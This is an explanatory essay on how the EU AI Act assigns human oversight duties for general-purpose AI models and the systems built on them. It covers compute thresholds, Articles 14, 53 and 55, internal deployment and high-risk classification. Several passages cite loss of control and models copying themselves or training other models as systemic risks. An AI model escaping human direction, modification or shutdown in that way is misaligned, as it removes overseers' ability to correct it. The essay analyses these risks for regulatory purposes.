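# Human oversight of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

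## How the Act divides duties between models, systems and the people responsible for them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until August 2028. For AI products, the duties depend on the level of risk. The Act bans a few practices, among them certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and similar systems, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Almost all other AI systems face no specific requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives their share as 85% of all AI systems, based on an estimate from the time of the original proposal.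 A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots, coding assistants and many other products run.

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Article 14 of the Act requires it for high-risk systems. Companies that develop general-purpose models have no duty of that name. Who must oversee a given model, if anyone, therefore depends on how the Act separates the model from the system around it, and on which organisation builds, sells or uses each.

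### Models and systems

The Act treats an AI model as a component of an AI system, not as a system in its own right, because a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying degrees of autonomy and derives from its input some output, such as a prediction, a text or a decision, that can affect the physical or digital world. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the finished product can itself serve many purposes, as a general chatbot can, the Act calls it a general-purpose AI system.

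The duties of a system's provider depend on the context of use. A model's provider, however, has duties that apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. For example, the provider of a language model has the same duties whether the model is used in a spam filter, which is subject to almost no system rules, or in a tool for ranking job applicants, which requires human oversight.

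AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, have no legal category of their own. In another set of answers, the European Commission says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, because it usually has some form of interface, will also be an AI system. In that case, the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

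### The actors along the chain

A provider develops a model or a system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A downstream provider is a provider whose AI system includes a model, whether its own or another company's. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and sells access to it. A software company builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retailer buys the tool to fill its vacancies. The laboratory is the provider of the model. The software company is a downstream provider and, because Annex III of the Act lists employment as a sensitive area, also the provider of a high-risk system. The retailer is the deployer. The people who could notice a wrongly rejected applicant work for the retailer, but their controls come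 from the software company, and the laboratory has much of the knowledge about how the model fails.

Two provisions are meant to pass that knowledge down the supply chain. Article 53 requires the model's provider to give downstream providers technical information. Article 25(4), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model.

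One company can hold several roles. A laboratory that puts its own model into its own chatbot is the provider of both and must meet both sets of rules. A company that modifies a model it bought can also become a model provider, but according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. Adapting a model for particular customers or tasks usually takes far less computation than that, so most companies that do so remain providers of systems alone.

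Supervision broadly follows the same division. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has also had sole authority over systems whose model comes from the same provider or from another company in the same undertaking, with exceptions that include systems in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. Although the laboratory's own chatbot and the software company's ranking tool run on the same model, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot and a national authority would supervise the ranking tool.

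### Which models count as general-purpose, and which carry systemic risk

"Significant generality" has no natural unit, so the Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article 3 defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers typically represent real numbers. A single addition or multiplication counts as one operation. The thresholds are totals for a model's whole training, not rates per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need a little over three years to reach 10^23 and more than three centuries to reach 10^25, so developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

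The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower threshold. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

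The criterion is only indicative. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above the threshold may not be general enough to qualify, while one below it may be. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces the guidelines' example of a model above 10^23 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Although it generates text, its range of tasks is too narrow for it to qualify as a general-purpose model.

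The second threshold, set in the Act itself, is a hundred times higher. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have capabilities that match those of the most advanced models and therefore to carry systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. The European Commission counts loss of control over the model among these risks. According to an estimate the Commission took from Epoch AI in 2024, training at this level cost tens of millions of euros. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

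The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to how much oversight it needs, because two models trained with equal computation may differ widely in what they can do unattended. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the computation threshold as one with systemic risk. The criteria include the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users and access to tools, and the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology advances.

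### Three forms of human involvement

"Human oversight" covers three arrangements that demand very different amounts of work from people. In the first, often called "human in the loop", a person approves each decision before it takes effect. In the second, "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. In the third, "human in command", a person or organisation decides whether, when and how to use the system.

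The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page provides a basis for each of these forms, though it does not use their names. Paragraph 5 is the clearest case of approval. A deployer that uses remote biometric identification, for example to recognise faces at a distance, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Paragraph 4 covers monitoring by requiring that overseers be able to detect anomalies and halt the system in a safe state. It also covers part of the third form, since overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to override its output. The deployer still makes the broader choice of whether to adopt a system.

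Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output of a high-risk system. The appropriate form of oversight depends on the system. Approving every output is feasible when decisions are few and slow enough for someone to examine each one. If an agent takes hundreds of steps in an hour, a person can at most approve selected steps and watch the rest.

### The timetable and the older models

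The Act's duties start on different dates, and the 2026 amendment, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates that matter most for Article 14.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Same duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
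| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as employment and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the rules for models began to apply in August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers did not. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office planned to spend the following year helping providers comply. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

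The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The EU legislature deferred them because technical standards were late and several member states had not set up the authorities to apply the requirements. The dates for the duties on models did not change, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe.

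Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they first supplied on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Until then, a model from early 2025 and a similar one from that autumn can be on sale under different obligations.

Older high-risk systems get a much larger concession, with no general end date. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recital adds that one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged recruitment tool from 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it. Neither the amended article nor the recital mentions replacing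 the underlying model with a newer one, which is the most likely change to a product of this kind.

### The legal weight of each kind of text

Much of the detail on oversight is outside the Act's articles, in texts with less legal force. The articles and annexes are binding. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, are not binding by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The remark about single units of an older system is in a recital.

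The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the law. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, describes the guidelines on the definition of an AI system as not legally binding, and those on general-purpose models have the same status. The guidelines' 10^23 criterion therefore has less legal force than the 10^25 threshold, which is part of Article 51. A provider could dispute the criterion before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the final authority on the Act's meaning. In practice few providers will ignore it, because the Commission also enforces the rules on models.

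Answers on the European Commission's website carry even less weight, and the Regulation prevails where they conflict with it. They can also be out of date. They give the new dates for high-risk requirements but still describe only unmodified systems marketed before 2 August 2026 as exempt, a cut-off that the amended Article 111(2) has replaced.

Codes of practice are voluntary, including the July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Providers can show that they meet their duties by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the AI Office may take their commitments under the code into account when it monitors them or sets a fine. A provider that does not sign may show compliance by other means. A recital of the 2026 amendment states that these codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The amendment also removed the Commission's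 power to approve a code by a formal act and so give it general validity across the Union.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that the European standardisation organisations draw up at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, unless an authority shows otherwise. For high-risk systems, a standard on human oversight could settle much of what Article 14 leaves open, which is one reason why the delay in standards was such a major factor in the decision to postpone.

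### The two routes to oversight of a model

The Act's first route to human oversight of a general-purpose model is Article 14, which applies to any high-risk system the model becomes part of. The system's provider must build in or specify the means of oversight, and the deployer's staff carry it out. If a different company developed the model, that company supplies information and technical access. None of this is compulsory before 2 December 2027.

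The second route, through the model, is already available. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, including loss of control, however the model is eventually used. The article does not specifically require human oversight, so the role people play depends on which mitigations the provider chooses and which the AI Office accepts.

A very large model inside a recruitment tool can fall under both the high-risk route and the systemic-risk route. A smaller model in the same tool falls only under the high-risk route, and a very large model in an ordinary chatbot falls only under the systemic-risk route. If the chatbot's model is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, neither route applies, and the companies concerned decide whether and how humans oversee it.

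## What the Act requires of a model's provider

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model and deals almost entirely with documents. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties concerning what the model can do and how well the provider protects it. Neither article mentions human oversight, but Article 55 arguably requires it implicitly.

### Article 53: four duties about information

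The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties. The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets out the minimum this documentation must contain. The provider must also give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the training content using a template from the AI Office.

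A provider must keep the technical documentation and the information for other companies up to date for the model's whole life. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count that life from the start of the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. They treat anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as further work on the same model. A provider that later trains its model to operate a web browser must therefore revise the existing documents.

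### What a downstream provider learns about the model

Of the four duties, the one towards downstream providers is the most relevant to oversight. The software company that builds a recruitment tool will have to give the retailer's staff a way to notice and override a bad ranking. To decide what the staff should look for, the company needs to know how the model goes wrong, such as whether it scores the same applicant differently when the layout of the application changes, or credits people with qualifications they do not have. The company can test for some of these faults, but the laboratory has seen far more of the model's behaviour.

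Annex XII sets the minimum that the provider must tell companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists items including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools and instructions needed for integration, and the origin of the training data. The provider must also describe how the model can interact with outside hardware or software, which bears directly on oversight because it shows where the model could take actions as well as produce text. The annex has no item for known failures, error rates, or ways a person could supervise the model.

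Article 53 partly fills this gap. Besides meeting the annex's minimum, the information must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. For the provider of a high-risk system, those obligations include complying with Article 14. A model provider that supplied every item in Annex XII but did not disclose its model's known tendency to invent facts would probably still breach Article 53.

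Article 53 does not specify how much detail a "good understanding" requires, and it protects the laboratory's trade secrets. The laboratory must include its evaluation results in the file for the authorities, but no provision of the article expressly entitles the software company to see them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, likens the information for downstream providers to a "model card", a standard summary of a model's intended uses, performance and known ways of failing, and concludes that the Act ensures downstream companies receive what they need. That seems too generous, since Annex XII requires much less than a good model card contains and the rest depends on how the laboratory interprets "good understanding".

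### What open-source models escape

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers. Those based outside the EU are also exempt from the Article 54 duty to appoint a representative there. They must all still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because releasing a model may reveal little about its training data. None of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk.

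| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
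| Duties of Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The provider must also publish the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour) and information on its architecture and use. A licence for research only does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A provider may still restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

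The exemption rests on the idea that an open model is already transparent, but the weights give a downstream company only part of the information it needs to design oversight. The company can test the model as much as it likes, but it does not learn what the developer observed during its own testing. Open-source general-purpose models are also not exempt from the written agreement required by Article 25(4), and it is hard to see how this will work when a developer posts its weights in a public repository and never learns who has downloaded them.

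A provider that openly releases a model with systemic risk cannot later switch off the copies on other people's computers. As the European Commission points out, others can also more easily circumvent or remove an open model's safeguards, so the provider may need to assess and mitigate the risks before release.

### Article 55: four duties about risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of an annotated copy of the Act that this American nonprofit maintains, gives the additional duties for models with systemic risk:

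- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
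- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

All of this takes human work, but a person who reads a test report is not overseeing the model while it operates. The duty to report incidents comes closer to such oversight, because a provider can report only what it notices. Teichmann infers that providers must collect data on how their models behave in use. Article 55 does not specify whether people or software should examine such data. Cybersecurity also supports oversight, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it where its developer cannot watch or stop it.

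These duties continue throughout the model's life. The European Commission expects some measures to run continuously, and more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The measures should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate" to the risks. A provider cannot avoid the duties through its existing or planned mitigations, because the Commission will not accept them as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk category.

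### Control and autonomy in the recitals and annexes

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page, which gives the Act's explanation of systemic risk, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model does not do what people want and they cannot correct it. It also lists models that copy themselves or train other models. According to the recital, a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its guardrails affect the level of risk. The recital does not prescribe a remedy for any of these risks.

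Autonomy is also one of the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model as having systemic risk when it falls below the computation threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page pairs it with scalability. The criterion only helps determine whether Article 55 applies. It does not oblige the provider to supervise a more autonomous model more closely, though assessing the model's risks should raise the question of whether to do so.

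### Whether Article 55 implies a duty of oversight

The argument that the Act implies a duty of human oversight starts from the risk of loss of control, which in the Code of Practice means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If Article 55 obliges a provider to mitigate that risk, the provider must keep people able to do these things, which is a large part of human oversight. Article 1, in the copy held by the policy archive AGORA, lends some support by making the promotion of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI part of the Act's purpose. The European Commission comes close to this reading in its answers on agents, where it explains that these providers' risk-management duties extend to a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents, but it does not say that people must oversee either.

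A provider can make loss of control less likely without having a person watch the model at work. It can withhold tools from the model, restrict who may use it or postpone its release. Article 55 also allows different methods, because a provider that does not follow the Code may demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

On the opposing reading, the legislature required human oversight only for systems and let the model's provider choose how to mitigate risks. The Act's structure favours this reading because Article 14 describes oversight in detail among the requirements for high-risk systems, while the chapter on models has no equivalent. Teichmann supports it on practical grounds, arguing that whoever can intervene in real time should be responsible for oversight, and that a model's creator cannot directly ensure that a person is in the loop when someone else deploys the model.

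Teichmann's point is convincing for the recruitment tool, because the laboratory has no one in the retailer's personnel department. It is much less convincing when the laboratory runs the model itself. A laboratory that sells access through its own servers can suspend a customer or withdraw the model, and when its own employees use the model, no other organisation can intervene. Teichmann's principle would then make the laboratory responsible for oversight. His reading of the Act also calls for some caution, because he quotes Article 53 as requiring providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", a phrase the article does not contain.

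The drafting history also gives some support to the opposing reading. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position reportedly included an Article 4a with general principles for AI systems and foundation models, then a common name for general-purpose models. These principles included "human agency and oversight". The final Act has no such article, but recital 27 lists the principle among seven non-binding ones from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The recital encourages developers to apply them, where possible, in the design and use of AI models. The legislature thus kept the idea as an aspiration rather than a general duty. That is evidence against reading Article 14 into the rules for models, but it proves little about loss of control, because a legislature can reject a broad principle for all AI and still expect the developers of the most capable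 models to keep them under control.

Article 55 most plausibly requires a result and leaves the method open. A provider would struggle to show that it had adequately mitigated the risk of loss of control if nobody could stop its model, or if nobody would find out that it needed stopping. To that extent, the article requires a form of human oversight at the points the provider controls. This does not imply that the provider must arrange for trained people to supervise each use of the model, as Article 14 and the related duties of deployers require for high-risk systems.

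### Models that only their developer uses

Laboratories also use models they have not released. They may, for example, have a model write code or run experiments to help develop its successor. In *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls it "an open question" whether the Act covers such use.

The duties of a model's provider depend on its placing the model on the EU market. Under Recital 97, as the European Commission summarises it, a model also counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception only if the system serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the system does not affect people's rights, and the model does not carry systemic risk. A model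 with systemic risk cannot meet the last condition, so Article 55 would apply if a laboratory gave its European staff a coding assistant built on such a model, even if no customer ever used the model.

The Commission's later guidelines are less clear. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights. The examples do not include using a model with systemic risk for other internal purposes. Since these are only examples, they do not override the recital, but a developer could cite the omission.

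A developer could also point out that Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place models on the market, but uses the phrase "putting into service" only for systems. On a literal reading, internal use of a model would have no legal effect. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive, because the models that leading laboratories use internally are generally already part of a system, with an interface and permissions, and recital 97 covers that case. The developer could also cite Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research considers this exception narrow, because it does not cover research aimed at products. A model that helps to build the laboratory's next commercial model would probably fall outside it.

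Whether the Act applies before a model is used is also disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service, but Article 55 names "development" as a source of the risks that a provider must assess and mitigate. Apollo Research gives priority to Article 2(8) and concludes that training a model does not by itself make the Act apply. The European Commission says that some duties apply during the development of models intended for the market, and it expects discussions with their providers to start early in that phase. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A laboratory that plans to sell a model must deal with the risks of training it, but the basis for any duty is weak if the laboratory never intends to release the model or use it in a working system.

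Another gap is that the Act may not apply at all if a laboratory confines a model to its offices in the United States. The arguments for covering internal use require some link with the EU, such as employees there who use the system or receive its output. Apollo Research notes that California's Senate Bill 53 takes a more direct approach, requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

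### When another company becomes the provider

Under the Commission's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model, the threshold for a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that used 10^22 FLOP to adapt that model to legal work would be at one two-thousandth of the threshold.

The original model's training compute is often secret, so if the modifying company cannot know or estimate it, the European Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

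The documents and copyright policy that Article 53 requires of a modifier need to cover only the modification. The guidelines set no such limit for Article 55. When a company modifies a model with systemic risk so heavily that it becomes the provider of the new model, that model also counts as one with systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect those risks.

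Computation is a poor guide to whether a change weakens a model's safeguards, which matters for oversight. A short training run, using far less than a third of the original computation, may be enough to weaken them. Recital 110 mentions the removal of guardrails as an influence on systemic risk. The company that modified the model could still count as its provider under the legal test, because a significant change in systemic risk is sufficient and the one-third rule is only indicative. But a company that relied on the rule alone would conclude that it had no duties as a model provider.

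Some laboratories let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. In such cases, the European Commission treats control of the weights as potentially important in deciding whether the laboratory or the customer has modified the model. If the laboratory has modified it, the change is part of the original model's lifecycle and the laboratory's duties continue.

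A company can become the provider of a model that it has not modified. If a laboratory outside the EU clearly and unequivocally excludes the use of its model on the EU market, and a software company sells a product there that contains the model, the European Commission regards the software company as the model's provider. If the model carries systemic risk, the software company must mitigate the risk of loss of control, even though it did not train the model and may not have access to the weights.

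## When Article 14 applies to a system built on a general-purpose model

Article 14 requires human oversight of a system built on a general-purpose model only if the Act classifies that system as high-risk. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, not on the model's size or ability. This test works much better for a tool with one use than for a chatbot with hundreds.

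### Two ways into the high-risk category

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. A system can also be high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or policing.

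The Digital Omnibus clarified the limits of the product route in July 2026. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A language model that explains a medical device's menus to a nurse would usually not be a safety component, but one that adjusts a drug dose would be. The provider's description of a system does not decide its classification. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) mentions software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Even if the provider describes it only as a way to save fuel, the European Commission would treat it as a safety component, because a failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide.

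Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, looks for departures from past patterns of decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on sale and must register the system.

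The recruitment tool in the earlier example uses personal data to evaluate applicants, which would count as profiling, so it could not use the exemption. A tool built on the same model that only converts applications to a common layout could probably use it. A general chatbot does not easily meet any of the four conditions, because its provider can hardly claim to intend it for a narrow task.

### How the Commission reads "intended purpose"

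The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has specified that use. A company that sells a general chatbot may have described it only as an assistant for any kind of work, though a customer can ask it to rank applicants, mark exams or assess a loan.

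Many such chatbots would be high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. The Commission will look at contracts, usage policies and advertising as well as the instructions.

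A provider cannot keep a system out of the high-risk category just by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service. If the provider's website shows a recruiter using the chatbot to shortlist applicants, the system is high-risk despite the ban. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material.

The Commission rejects the argument that a system is not high-risk because a person makes the final decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a person's involvement does not change the system's intended purpose or area of use, so it does not affect classification. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by supplying the human oversight that the category requires. In recruitment, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the key consideration is how much the system actually influences decisions, and giving a human the formal final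 say will not necessarily keep the system out of the category.

Human work can still matter under Article 6(3), depending on whether it comes before or after the system's. A system that tidies the wording of an assessment a recruiter has already written improves a completed human activity, whereas one that writes the assessment for the recruiter to approve does not.

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category by dividing a product into parts. If several systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the Commission will classify them as one system. It treats agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose the same way.

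### Whether the draft reaches too far

Read literally, the draft would classify any chatbot or office assistant as high-risk if its provider advertises it for every kind of work without excluding the sensitive kinds. The provider would have to manage risks, compile technical documentation, assess conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system, possibly for uses it never considered. As Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out, these duties apply to the specific product, so a company's general risk management does not satisfy them.

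The draft also fits awkwardly with the Act's own terms. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the European Commission acknowledges in the draft that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Yet the draft treats the foreseeability of a high-risk use as a sign that the provider intended it. Article 25 makes a customer responsible for turning a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, but the customer could not do so if the original provider's silence had already made the system high-risk.

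The Commission's approach has a good practical justification. If providers could keep a system out of the high-risk category by not mentioning high-risk uses, a provider with vague advertising would have lighter duties than a competitor that openly named recruitment as a use. The laboratory is also far better placed than an employer to test a chatbot and change its interface. A provider can avoid the duties by clearly excluding high-risk uses everywhere it describes the system.

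That option may limit the rule's effect more than its wording suggests, because rewriting a usage policy and some advertising costs far less than a conformity assessment. Providers will probably exclude high-risk uses from most general chatbots, leaving the duties to fall on the customers who try them for such uses anyway.

Lawyers disagree about how broad the draft is. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) finds that it covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed, and that the Article 6(3) exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The Mondaq note about gas appliances credits the Commission with resisting a broad reading, since most smart-home appliances stay outside the high-risk category. The draft is broad on general-purpose systems, at least. The Commission's argument is strong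 where a provider promotes a high-risk use, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes uses described in promotional material. The argument is weaker where the provider has not mentioned such uses, and a court could reject it.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue these guidelines. The consultation on the late draft closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of the year. According to the draft, the Commission will also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14, and is preparing others on Article 25. Neither set appears to have come out by early December.

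Technical standards offer little help so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems is finished, on quality management. The rest, including the one on human oversight, are still in development. The final guidelines will not be binding, but according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), national authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

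### What Article 14 requires of the design

The European Commission's consolidated text shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must therefore design for oversight before anyone buys the product. Thorough testing before release does not satisfy the paragraph, and neither does an audit of past decisions.

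A company that builds on another company's model can choose what the screen shows, which data the model receives and which actions the system may take, but it usually cannot change how the model arrives at its answers.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Oversight is particularly important for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and accuracy, but the provider cannot use it to make up for a poor system.

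Foreseeable misuse covers much more when a system accepts free text. A manager could ask the recruitment tool which applicants are likely to become pregnant, and the model might answer, whereas a conventional scoring program has no field for typing such a question.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the recruitment tool, the provider could hide the model's ranking until the recruiter has read the application, or instruct the retailer to reread fifty rejected applications each week. In either case the provider, not the retailer, must identify the measure before the product reaches the market.

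A provider that cannot alter the model has an incentive to leave most of the oversight to the deployer's staff, and paragraph 3 seems to permit this. But under paragraph 1, if the design makes effective oversight impossible, the provider cannot fix that by telling staff to be careful.

### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 lists five things overseers must be able to do with the system. The provider has to enable overseers to do them "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not guarantee that they will. A general-purpose model makes each of the five harder to enable.

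Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. This is harder with a general-purpose model than with a camera that reads number plates, whose maker can state its error rate at night or in rain. A general-purpose model can attempt any task someone can put into words, and the quality of its answer may change with the phrasing. The software company can narrow the problem by testing the model on job applications alone, which it needs to do anyway, but it cannot test every way a recruiter might word a request.

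Monitoring is also difficult, because a person can recognise an anomaly only if they have an idea of normal output. A recruiter may read forty well-written assessments and find nothing odd in any of them, even if the tool consistently marks down applicants who took a career break. The pattern appears only in a comparison of hundreds of cases, which an individual overseer never sees unless the tool provides it. If the laboratory replaces the model with a newer version, what staff have learned about its faults may also no longer be true.

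Overseers must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provision requires only awareness, but a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Language models make this harder because they can state a false claim as fluently as a true one, which gives readers little reason to doubt one sentence more than another. Staff who use the same model all day to draft emails, where its mistakes rarely matter, may trust it just as much when it assesses applicants.

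They must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A credit score has a fixed place on a scale, but "a promising candidate with some gaps" does not, and the model may use the phrase for two applicants of very different quality. The recruiter can ask the model to explain the ranking, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the ranking. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and gives hiring as an example of where this matters.

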